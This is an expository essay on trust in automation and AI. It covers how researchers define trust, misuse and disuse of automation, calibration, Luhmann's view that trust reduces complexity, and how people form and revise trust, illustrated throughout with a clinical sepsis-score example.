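# Trust in automation and the willingness to rely on systems under uncertainty

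## What trust in automation means and where the idea came from

Trust in automation is the attitude of a person who depends on a machine or program for part of a task and cannot fully check what it does. Engineers and psychologists began to study it closely in the 1980s, among people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft, and their vocabulary has since spread to artificial intelligence in medicine, policing and finance. Lee and See, whose 2004 review *Trust in automation* gathered much of this vocabulary, define automation broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes both a ship's autopilot and a program that ranks patients by risk.

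Suppose a doctor is on night duty in an emergency department. A program that reads the hospital's electronic records gives one patient a high risk score for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. He looks tired but not very ill. The doctor cannot recompute the score, because a statistical model combined dozens of measurements using weights she has never seen. If she ignores it and he has sepsis, a delay of hours could kill him, but acting on it could mean giving strong antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes a real program of this kind, Sepsis Watch, which its developers piloted with an emergency department and which was used mainly by nurses.

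### From belief to reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can refer to several different things in the doctor's situation. One is the program's trustworthiness, which is how well it can serve her goal. Here, that means how well its high scores identify the patients who are developing sepsis in this hospital tonight. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what she thinks of it.

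She has beliefs about the score. A colleague told her that it caught a case last month, and she remembers two alerts that came to nothing. Her trust is the attitude that grows out of such beliefs, and it is partly a feeling of ease or unease with the number. This attitude leads to an intention, such as to take blood cultures and start treatment. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the score.

Lee and See took this sequence of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. It is useful because one step does not always lead to the next. People may trust a system and intend to use it but not do so, because they have no time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Behaviour also depends on workload and on self-confidence, meaning a person's estimate of how well they would do the task without the system. The doctor may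 trust the score but not act on it for an hour because a car crash has filled the department. She may also distrust the score but treat the patient because hospital rules require treatment above a certain number.

### Two definitions of trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions are necessary. If a doctor could work out a patient's risk herself, or if nothing depended on the answer, the question of trust would not come up.

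An older definition, from management research, has been at least as influential. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The definition centers on readiness to be exposed to loss, whereas Lee and See's centers on an evaluation of the agent.

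The two definitions are fairly close. Mayer and colleagues also keep behaviour out of theirs, because a person takes a risk only by acting on trust. In their model, people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation and act if the trust is greater. At one point they even call the willingness an attitude. Still, Lee and See had a reason to define trust as an attitude that comes before willingness. Willingness is close to intention, and other things besides trust shape intentions. A doctor in her first month may be willing to rely on a program's score that she doesn't think much of, because she thinks even less of her own judgment. She would appear trusting if asked what she is willing to do, but not if asked what she thinks of the program.

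Readers of the research face a practical problem because studies that report results about "trust" may measure different things. One study gives people a questionnaire about the system, another asks whether they would let it decide, and a third counts how often they accept its advice. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal; an observer who saw only the cooperation would mistake it for trust. They therefore want researchers to measure the causes of trust, trust itself and its outcomes separately.

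Browne and colleagues, who adopt Lee and See's definition for clinical AI, likewise hold that nobody can infer trust from one specific behaviour. They also distinguish asking for a system's recommendation from following it, though many authors call both reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers still measure well-matched trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users agree with the AI and follow it. When researchers using such measures report that a design "increased trust", they may have found only that people accepted more advice.

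A second difficulty is whether a machine can be an object of trust at all. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of its own. They argue that a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, and that the accuracy of the forecasters only changes how large he thinks the risk is. A sepsis score looks much like a weather forecast, so on a strict reading of the 1995 definition, the doctor would be using the program to estimate a risk rather than trusting it.

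Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but argue that it carries those of its designers, who build it for a purpose, and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially machines that talk. The medical literature mostly still uses both definitions. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of three decades of work, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) adapt Mayer's wording to a clinician who is willing to adopt a system's recommendations. They interpret the "benevolence" of software as human oversight, safety constraints and limits on intended use. The people around the system provide these, which suggests that some of what is called trust in AI is trust in a hospital or a manufacturer.

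### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave names to the ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance: people stop monitoring the system, or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. (They had a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without thinking about the people left to do the rest of it.)

They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the condition is. For example, if one patient in 100 has sepsis, and an alarm sounds for that patient and for ten of the other 99, then ten of the eleven alarms are false, and a busy doctor will soon start ignoring them.

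Lee and See's example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) sets out the causes. About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, a running estimate of position from speed and heading. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it no longer corrected for wind and current.

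The officers on watch had chances to notice that something was wrong. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one but did not check by eye which buoy it was. He later explained that the console display had shown he didn't need to. The next officer on watch never saw the following buoy but told the captain that he had. He also did nothing when lookouts reported a flashing red light and then blue and white water ahead.

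The label "misuse" describes only part of the event. The investigators named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train its officers, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. No one measured the officers' trust. The chief officer's explanation is good evidence that he trusted the display, but the second officer's false report to the captain is harder to attribute to trust in a machine.

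Lee and See's example of disuse comes from the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. One operator, who had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire before a computer came between him and the plant, told Zuboff, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." His unease was reasonable, since he had lost the evidence he used to tell whether things were going well.

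### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse describe behaviour. To describe how well the attitude behind it fits the system, Lee and See use three further terms.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. If seven in ten of a program's alerts are right, a doctor who thinks each one is nearly certain to be right overtrusts the program, and one who thinks they are uninformative undertrusts it (Lee and See call this "distrust"). Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse. Statisticians use the word differently. They call a risk score calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk fall ill. A score can be calibrated in that sense while its users trust it far too much or far too little.

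Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. If a new version of the program raises the share of correct alerts from five in ten to nine in ten and the doctor's trust hardly changes, her resolution is poor. Her trust might have been well calibrated to one of the versions by luck, but it cannot have been to both.

Specificity is how far trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between moments. A doctor who trusts the program's sepsis score but not its forecast of who will return to hospital within a month shows functional specificity. Temporal specificity would have saved the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers trusted the position on the console as much after the GPS receiver lost its signal as before, when it deserved much less trust. The case also shows why calibration on average isn't enough, because trust that is right for a system's usual performance can be badly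 wrong at a critical moment. These definitions don't settle how to measure an attitude and a capability on a common scale.

### From people to control rooms to clinics

Researchers studied trust between people before they studied trust in machines. In the late 1950s the psychologist Morton Deutsch studied trust in situations where people had something to lose. In the 1960s Julian Rotter treated it as a personality trait, a general expectation that one can rely on what others say. Sociologists also studied trust, notably Niklas Luhmann, who saw it as a way of reducing complexity. The engineer Thomas Sheridan extended the idea to machines, arguing in 1975, and again with a colleague in 1984, that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other.

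Bonnie Muir turned the suggestion into a research programme. In 1987 she proposed a model of how users could match their trust in decision aids to what the aids can do, which Wong and colleagues consider the first study centred on trust in automation. Zuboff's account of the mills followed in 1988. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray named performance, process and purpose as the grounds on which people trust a machine. Experiments in those years typically used a microworld, a simplified simulation of a real plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported two such experiments and concluded that models of trust between people capture some important aspects of trust in machines.

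Trust in automation resembles trust between people in some ways but not all. Lee and See report an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to another operator but were actually using the same controller. Trust predicted the decision to hand over control more strongly when participants thought their partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, their sense of how trustworthy they themselves appeared also influenced the decision. The experimenters' explanation was that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that it stays with them when the partner is a machine. The doctor with the sepsis score, who will sign the chart alone, is in the same position as the participants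 who knew their partner was a machine.

Aviation supplied much of the other early evidence. By the late 1990s, human-factors researchers had spent over a decade studying cockpit automation, according to the US National Academies, which noted similar effects in process control, ships and medical systems. Medical software at that time mostly applied fixed rules, such as a warning when two prescribed drugs interact. Trust research shifted towards programs that learn from data after these came into use. In Wong and colleagues' count, 2024 was the first year in which papers on trust in AI outnumbered papers on trust in automation, by 264 to 214. Part of this shift may be relabelling, since Wong and colleagues also complain that researchers often conflate the two.

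The people whose trust is in question have changed. The early theory was about a trained operator who supervised one system, shift after shift. Even then, the training was partly an ideal, since the *Royal Majesty*'s owner had bought none of the courses that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. Today the person at risk may be a patient. *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems* (2024) reports an experiment on patients, who have no training on the system and little chance to watch it over time. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel's five model cases include public health surveillance and resource allocation, where an AI system can affect people who never see its output.

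The other change is more fundamental because it affects what calibration can mean. In a simulated dairy, the operator finds out whether the pump worked. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust presupposes an "oracle", some way to establish whether the machine was right, and that researchers applied the idea to medicine, law enforcement and investment without checking whether one exists there. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool for the shorter of two paths. Anyone can measure the paths, but nobody can say which one would have spared her a fall in the storm, which may be what she most needed to know.

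They argue this rather than test it in an experiment, and they grant that calibration works for well-defined problems. Medicine has plenty of those. For example, a biopsy can often settle whether a scan showed a tumour. The sepsis score is harder to check. If the doctor treats the patient and he stays well, she can't tell whether the program was wrong or the treatment worked. The hospital can compare scores with outcomes over thousands of patients, but its doctors will have treated many of those with high scores, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The doctor may work with the program for years and learn little about how far to trust it.

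## How trust reduces complexity and makes uncertainty tolerable

A doctor who can learn little about how far to trust a sepsis score still has to decide tonight whether to act on it. She would never get to the patient if she first tried to work out everything that could make the score wrong and everything that could follow from believing it. Niklas Luhmann thought that people face this problem in almost everything they do, and that trust is one way they deal with it. *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), a revised translation whose part on trust first appeared in German in 1968, argues that trust reduces complexity. The world holds more possibilities than anyone can respond to, and a person who trusts takes only some of them into account.

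### An over-complex future

Luhmann starts with the extreme case of a person who has no trust. This person could not get up in the morning, because anything might happen. He could not protect himself by distrusting particular things either, because every precaution relies on something else. Someone who locks the door against burglars, for instance, trusts the lock. Luhmann finds this picture instructive but spurious, and he bases his argument instead on the problem that trust solves in ordinary life. He finds that problem in the relation between the present and the future.

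The future holds far more possibilities than can ever become real, and people cannot plan unless they narrow them down. Trust lets them do this, or in Luhmann's words, "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". Luhmann distinguishes the present future, which is the future as people see it now when they make decisions, from the future present, which is what they later live through. Trust narrows only the present future and does not by itself bring about the outcome people have in mind.

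The sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985) argue in *Trust as a Social Reality* that if people gave every possible event the same probability, the future would look so complex that no action would be rational. People therefore have to treat most possible events as if their probability were zero. One way to do this is to predict, by collecting information about causes and concluding that some futures are too remote to plan for. But even in a fully deterministic universe, nobody would have the time and resources to work out all the consequences that matter. Trust lets people act anyway, because to trust is to live as if certain possible futures will not occur. Lewis and Weigert consider trust a faster and more thorough way to reduce complexity than prediction, and one that takes fewer resources.

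Suppose the sepsis score can mislead the doctor in three ways. Someone may have entered a wrong temperature or laboratory value. The patient may be unlike the people whose records the developers used to build the model, perhaps because he takes a drug that keeps his heart rate down. Or the hospital may have set an alert threshold that doesn't suit this department. Each fault is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For illustration, assume the faults are independent, with a 2% chance of a wrong input, 5% of an unusual patient and 10% of a wrong threshold.

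| Wrong input | Unusual patient | Wrong threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 83.79% |
| no | no | yes | 9.31% |
| no | yes | no | 4.41% |
| yes | no | no | 1.71% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.49% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.19% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.09% |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.01% |

A doctor who trusts the score acts as if only the top row existed. Her perceived complexity, meaning the number of possible states, failures and outcomes she feels obliged to consider before acting, has dropped from eight combinations to one. None of the other seven has become less likely, however, and together they still have a probability of about 16%. (Not every fault would change the score enough to matter, so the chance of a wrong recommendation is lower than that.)

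If the doctor compares the entered values with the chart and finds them correct, she actually eliminates the four rows with a wrong input. This check takes several minutes and raises the probability that nothing is wrong only from 83.8% to 85.5%. The other faults are harder to check because she would need to know whose records went into the model and how the hospital chose its threshold. With ten possible faults instead of three, there would be 1,024 combinations.

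Cuenu Cabezas and Bravo Copete (2026), in *Descomplejizar el mundo social*, read Luhmann similarly, arguing that trust eases complexity by letting people act but does not remove it. Martin Hartmann rejects the idea that trust reduces complexity, because he considers trust itself highly complex. That alone doesn't count against the example, since an attitude can be complicated to explain and still simplify a decision, much as a complicated model can produce a single score.

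The example also shows why trust involves tolerating uncertainty as well as narrowing what a person considers. A doctor who trusts the score can recognize, if asked, that it may be wrong, and still go ahead. Tolerating uncertainty means being able to act in this way while knowing that the outcome is open. If she believed instead that the other seven rows were impossible, she would be mistaken and would have no uncertainty to tolerate.

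### The leap beyond the evidence

Trust needs some evidence but goes beyond it. Georg Simmel, the German sociologist on whom Luhmann drew, placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. Someone who knew everything would not need it, and someone who knows nothing about an object can gamble on it but has no reason to trust it. Lewis and Weigert add that knowledge alone never produces trust. Experience gives people a starting point for a mental "leap" beyond what reason and experience would justify. Luhmann similarly describes the person who trusts as overdrawing on the available information. Möllering (2007) agrees that researchers should look for good reasons for trust, such as a favourable bet, a familiar routine or past experience, but holds that trust must always go beyond them.

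Suppose the doctor has seen 40 alerts, and 36 of them were right. That record is useful evidence about similar patients. But if the next alert concerns a man with a rare blood disorder, on a night when the laboratory has just changed its equipment, the record is little help in judging whether the alert is right. If she acts on the alert without asking whether the record still applies, she has made the leap beyond her evidence. Lewis and Weigert locate trust at the point where people no longer want further evidence, which is also where they may stop monitoring.

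People make the leap of trust partly because others do. Luhmann calls this "trust in trust", and Lewis and Weigert take it as a reason to treat trust as a property of groups and relationships, whereas Lee and See treat trust as one person's attitude. For example, a new doctor in a hospital sees the nurses and senior colleagues act on a program's alerts and does the same. If those colleagues started in the same way, the whole department may trust the program on very little evidence, and each person will think that many others have checked it.

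Emotion also helps people trust beyond what the evidence supports. Lewis and Weigert argue that trust always combines reasons with emotion, and that without emotion only a calculated prediction would remain. They hypothesize that the more the emotion outweighs the reasons, the less contrary evidence will weaken the relationship.

Distrust also reduces complexity. Lewis and Weigert point out that it too prescribes a course of action, namely suspicion, monitoring and the use of safeguards. A doctor who is undecided about the sepsis score has to consider all eight combinations, but one who distrusts it doesn't, because she will examine the patient herself whichever of them holds.

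Reducing complexity therefore cannot be the whole reason why people trust, because distrust reduces it too. Luhmann's answer, as Frederiksen (2017) explains it in the encyclopedia entry *Trust*, is that distrust takes more effort, because a distrustful person has to investigate, control and calculate, and a trusting person does not. Lewis and Weigert also conclude that no safeguard is foolproof and that people eventually fall back on some kind of trust. The doctor who orders a second blood test because she doubts the score, for example, still relies on the laboratory that runs it. Lewis and Weigert don't think distrust is always a fault, though, and they cite political science research holding that democracies benefit when citizens distrust those in office.

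### Trust in a system

The doctor has probably never met anyone who built the sepsis program. In small communities, people mostly trusted those they knew. Luhmann argued that people in modern societies deal with too many strangers for this and depend instead on system trust, which is trust in an institution or technical system rather than a known person. Lewis and Weigert give the example of someone who buys an appliance from an unknown salesman because a company's warranty covers it. People likewise sell houses to strangers because they expect the state to enforce the contract.

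System trust has a different basis from trust between friends. A betrayal would hurt both friends, and Luhmann thinks this prospect protects their trust even when one of them could gain by breaking it. Hardly any such bond exists between a person and a bank or a computer program. System trust depends instead on the impression that "everything seems in proper order", as Lewis and Weigert put it.

Frederiksen describes how systems absorb complexity and hide it from their users, who then have to consider only whether the system performs reliably, not how it works. Luhmann's standard example is money. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without knowing how the customer earned it or what the central bank did that morning. The sepsis score does something similar when it turns dozens of measurements into one number. The eight combinations still exist, but the developers and the hospital's technical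 staff now have to deal with them, and the doctor usually can't tell whether they have done so.

A system can still appear to work after it has failed, as the console on the *Royal Majesty* did. Conversely, a single event can destroy trust in a system that mostly works. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first published in 1988) mentions the discovery that researchers have falsified data to publish spectacular results. Trust or confidence may collapse suddenly after such news.

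### Confidence and trust

In the same essay, Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence. Confidence is the normal case. People go for a walk on a Sunday afternoon without considering that a car might leave the road and hit them, partly because this is rare and partly because they wouldn't know what else to do. Trust requires a choice. Someone who buys a used car or leaves a babysitter unsupervised in the apartment could have decided otherwise, but goes ahead even though it may turn out badly.

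The difference between confidence and trust is whether the outcome depends on something the person decided earlier, not how likely a bad outcome is. It shows in how people react. A pedestrian hit by a car blames the driver, while someone who buys a bad car may blame the seller but also regrets buying it. Luhmann adds a condition from Morton Deutsch, that people need trust only when the possible damage may be greater than the advantage they seek. Otherwise, they can simply calculate that the risk is acceptable.

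One of Luhmann's examples is a visit to the doctor. A sick person can suffer alone or seek treatment. Even when seeking treatment is plainly sensible or unavoidable, it is a matter of trust as long as the patient sees it as his own choice. If he sees no alternative, the same visit can express confidence in the medical system. Luhmann regards the difference as largely a question of how people define their situation.

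A patient whose hospital runs the sepsis program on every emergency department record cannot decline it and may not know it exists. In Luhmann's terms, he can have confidence in the hospital, but he neither trusts nor distrusts the program because he has made no decision about it. The doctor does have a decision to make if she can ignore the score. If the hospital requires her to start treatment above a certain score, she moves closer to the patient's position.

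Lee and See's definition would classify this patient differently. It requires uncertainty and vulnerability but not choice, so he could have a trusting or distrustful attitude towards an AI system he cannot refuse, and someone could find out which by asking him. Luhmann's distinction is useful for asking what that attitude can change.

People who lack trust hold back from acting. Luhmann's examples include investors who keep their capital out of industry and patients who don't take medication early. People who lack confidence in a system they can't leave have no such option. "One can only feel unhappy and complain about it," he writes, and he expects alienation to follow. A hospital couldn't detect patients' unease by counting how many of them its program scored. But that unease might lead a patient to put off his next visit, which is a decision he does control. Luhmann thought a loss of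 confidence could lead to a loss of trust in this way, and that each could then deepen the other, but he denied that this was inevitable. A person may have a low opinion of a system and still have good experiences with one member of it, such as a careful doctor.

Confidence can also turn into trust once people can avoid a relationship, or believe that they can. Luhmann mentions elections, which give voters a choice about who governs them. A hospital that lets patients refuse AI scoring would have the same effect. It would also pass some of the complexity to the patient, who would have to compare being scored with not being scored. If he refused and the staff then missed his sepsis, he might blame himself, which he would have had no reason to do without the choice.

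### Trust as a bet and trust without calculation

Luhmann's account has rivals on both sides. Diego Gambetta, who edited the volume in which the 1988 essay appeared, treats trust as a subjective probability, a person's own estimate of how likely it is that someone else will act as hoped. The sociologist James Coleman developed a similar idea into a rule for decisions, which Frederiksen summarises. Let *p* be the probability that the other party proves trustworthy, *G* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they don't. It is rational to trust when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

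*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*

The doctor might consider sending a patient home because his score is low. If she thinks missing a case of sepsis is 99 times as bad as freeing a bed is good, then by this rule she should rely on the score only if she thinks it is more than 99% likely to be right.

Defining trust as a probability has a practical advantage over Luhmann's view that trust excludes some possible futures from consideration. A probability is on the same scale as the system's accuracy, so comparing the two shows how much too high or too low a person's trust is. Calibration is harder to define if trust always goes beyond the evidence, because a belief that matched the evidence exactly would then be a prediction, and every act of trust would go at least slightly too far.

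The rule is less convincing as a description of what people do. Other theorists in the same tradition object that people lack the capacity for such calculations and mostly rely on rules of thumb. Writers who deny that trust involves any calculation raise a deeper objection. The Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup observed that people don't investigate another person's character while they trust them, and start to form a picture of it when something has put them on their guard.

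For *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen (2014) interviewed 19 people in Denmark to look for evidence on this dispute. He recruited them partly through a school, a social services department and a homeless shelter, so that their circumstances varied widely, and talked to each for 90 to 120 minutes. He asked them to compare their trust in friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers rather than explain why they trusted someone, because people who trust can always produce a justification and don't want to seem gullible.

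He concluded that trust and what he calls risk are separate ways of meeting uncertainty. In a state of risk, people consider possible outcomes and what they might regret. When they trust, the future is just as open, but they experience it as unthreatening. His interviewees kept the two apart by classing certain people, situations or objects as risky. One man would not lend money to friends, so he did not have to judge whether a particular friend would repay him. Another, asked who could borrow his car, considered his daughter's driving and his sister's, and ruled both out. He trusted his son "a hundred percent" and offered no assessment of his driving.

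The most telling case is that of Yvonne, who ran out of petrol and accepted a lift from a stranger. She thought about what might happen only once she was sitting in his car, and then she asked him to pull over. The man was being kind and she had learned nothing bad about him, but she was now considering more possible outcomes. If trust were an estimate of probability, it is hard to see why her estimate should have fallen at that moment. Frederiksen infers that trust has already ended once a person needs to ask whether the other is trustworthy.

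The interviews can be read in other ways. Yvonne may have made a quick, unconscious estimate at the roadside and a more careful one in the car. People often leave out their reasoning when they describe old decisions, and 19 interviews are too few to show how trust works in general. Frederiksen accepts that trust can look like a gamble to an observer, since it can always turn out to be misplaced, but he denies that it feels like one to the person who trusts.

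Frederiksen also deliberately left out trust in institutions, experts and systems because he suspected that people experience it differently. If his conclusion did apply to AI, it would cast doubt on studies in which users rate their trust before each recommendation, since giving the rating would itself make them think in terms of risk. It might also mean that both accounts describe the same doctor at different times. Frederiksen thinks that strangers who become friends move gradually from risk to trust. A doctor might likewise weigh each alert during her first weeks with the program and later act on alerts without weighing them. The probability account would then be the better guide to whether her habit is justified.

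### How much of this is theory

Luhmann did not claim to have tested his theory. In his preface, written in the winter of 1967/8, he admits that statements about trust were still very far from resting on sound methods, and he calls the gap between theory and empirical work inevitable but not unbridgeable. Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited his book and admire it, write that he describes processes within his own framework and offers no explanations as such. His descriptions still draw on much research by others. Lewis and Weigert also base their argument that trust reduces complexity on concepts and everyday examples.

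The claim that trust reduces complexity combines several claims that researchers could test separately. One is that people who trust a system are more likely to rely on it. Experiments support this, including the one with the simulated pasteurisation plant. But its participants might have handed the pump over to the controller either because they thought a failure was unlikely or because they no longer thought about the possibility of failure. Only the second explanation is Luhmann's. Frederiksen's interviews fit it better than they fit the idea of trust as a calculated bet, but they concern trust between people, and he did not count the outcomes his interviewees had in mind.

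A more direct test would measure the number of failures a person considers separately from the probability they give to each. Researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same sepsis program, with the same error rate, and raise trust in one group by telling its members that a respected colleague relies on it. Everyone would then list what they would want to rule out before acting. The results could show either or both of two effects. If Luhmann is right, the more trusting group should write shorter lists. If trust is a subjective probability, that group should judge each failure less likely, whatever the length of its lists.

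Tolerance of uncertainty would need its own measure, such as how readily clinicians act after researchers tell them plainly that the score may be wrong. The lists would also have to come before researchers ask how likely it is that someone entered a wrong laboratory value, because asking would remind clinicians of that possibility.

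## How people form and revise trust in a system

Clinicians who wrote such lists would already have some trust in the program, and a month of alerts would change it. Psychologists have studied where this initial trust comes from, what kinds of information people use to revise it, and how much a single mistake reduces it.

### Performance, process and purpose

People can base their trust in a machine on information about what it does, how it works or why someone built it. Lee and Moray named these three grounds performance, process and purpose, and Lee and See built their own account on them.

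Performance covers the system's current and past operation, including how reliable and predictable it is. The doctor's record of 36 correct sepsis alerts out of 40 is evidence about performance. Process concerns whether the system's algorithm suits the situation. If she learns that the program depends heavily on heart rate, she has a reason to doubt it for a patient whose medication keeps his heart rate down, even if it has never been wrong about anyone she treated. Purpose covers what the designers meant the system to do and whether people are using it for that. If the developers built the program to pick out patients who need a doctor quickly, a doctor who sends someone home because of a low score is using it for something else, and its good record on alerts is weak evidence that this is safe.

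People also use one kind of information about a system to infer another. After seeing the program catch several early cases, the doctor may infer that it follows trends in the measurements rather than single values. If what she sees contradicts that inference, she trusts the program less. Lee and See also report, from research on relationships between people, that trust based on several kinds of information can be quite stable, while trust based on only one is easily lost. A doctor who knows only the program's record has no other reason to trust it when it makes a mistake.

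Muir expected the three grounds to matter in the order psychologists had proposed for couples, who first find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in each other. In their experiments, Muir and Moray found the reverse, with faith important at the start. Lee and See attribute this to the operators reading about the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything, which left them only its purpose to judge it by. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates (*Revisiting human-machine trust*, 2021), dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Because the procedure was the same, a difference in the available information doesn't obviously explain the different result.

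### Reasoning, comparison and feeling

Two doctors with the same information about the sepsis program may trust it differently, because people process information in more than one way. Lee and See distinguish analytic, analogical and affective processes.

In the analytic process, the doctor reasons from evidence. She counts how many alerts were right, asks whether tonight's patient resembles the earlier ones, and weighs the harm a mistake could do. This is a good way to work out how much trust the program deserves, but Lee and See doubt that trust usually develops this way, as do the critics of Coleman's rule.

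The analogical process takes less effort. The doctor puts the program in a category and trusts it as much as she trusts that category. She may trust it because the hospital's safety committee approved it, because the same company makes a reliable heart monitor, or because a colleague speaks well of it. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this, even though people had experienced the alarms themselves. Trust of this kind can collapse when conditions become abnormal, because the category no longer fits. For instance, if the committee approved the program for adults, its approval gives the doctor no assurance that the program works for a child.

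The affective process is emotional. The doctor may feel uneasy when a low score appears beside a patient who is grey and sweating, perhaps before she can say what is wrong. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an affective response, and they think feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling experiment in which healthy participants sweated slightly before they made risky choices and began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. In related research, patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse at a gambling task, although their reasoning was intact. These studies are good evidence that feelings help people decide under uncertainty. They didn't test trust in machines, so the claim that feelings dominate it is partly an extrapolation.

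If trust depends on feeling as well as reasoning, a hospital that sends its doctors a table of a program's accuracy figures may change their trust less than it expects. The table helps doctors who are reasoning about the program, but does little for one who still remembers how she felt when it missed one of her patients.

### Trust before first use

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's article and divided trust into three kinds, based on what makes it vary. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) summarises them. Dispositional trust is what a person brings to any automated system because of personality, beliefs and background. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how hard the task is, how busy the person is and what mood they are in. Learned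 trust comes from experience with the particular system.

Dispositional trust matters most before first use, when people have no experience with the system. Lee and See likewise hold that a general tendency to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship goes on. Reputation also matters early, as when a new doctor copies her colleagues. Situational trust can change within a shift. The doctor may trust the program more at four in the morning, when the department is full and she is exhausted, than she did at midnight, even though the program has not changed and she has learned nothing new about it.

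In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured the effect of disposition in an experiment with 240 adults. Participants rated their general tendency to trust automation on a five-point scale and later estimated how often an AI assistant would be right. Each additional point on the scale was associated with an estimate about 8 percentage points higher. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. But participants gave an estimate before each of three tasks, so they made the second and third estimates after seeing the same assistant work on a different task.

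A trusting disposition need not make people careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they leave this for others to investigate.

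### Faults in a simulated juice plant

Researchers have to measure learned trust repeatedly to find out how it changes. Lee and Moray did this in 1992 by having participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could control parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. The experimenters introduced faults, some temporary and others continuing.

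Lee and Moray first tried to predict each rating from the plant's performance, which they measured as output divided by input, and from whether a fault was present. Both mattered. But this simple model ignored the past, so they added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the resulting equation as follows:

*T*(*t*) = *φ*₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁*φ*₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂*φ*₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

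Here *T*(*t*) is trust after trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance and *F* is whether a fault occurred. The weights *A*₁ and *A*₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and *A*₂ is negative if faults lower trust. The coefficient *φ*₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over, while *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still count. The last term, *a*(*t*), is random variation. Because faults are represented separately from performance, a fault can reduce trust in this model even if the operator compensates for it and output stays the same.

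The *φ*₁ term gives trust inertia. Suppose *φ*₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points on the trial when it happens. If nothing else changes and *φ*₃ is zero, the loss shrinks by 40% on each later trial, to 1.2 points, then 0.72, then about 0.43.

Lee and Moray found in the ratings that most of a fault's effect on trust came at once, and the rest was spread over later trials. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee also reports that both passing and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. After a passing fault, trust fell and then recovered. Under a continuing fault, it declined until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. When reliability improved, trust did not recover fully.

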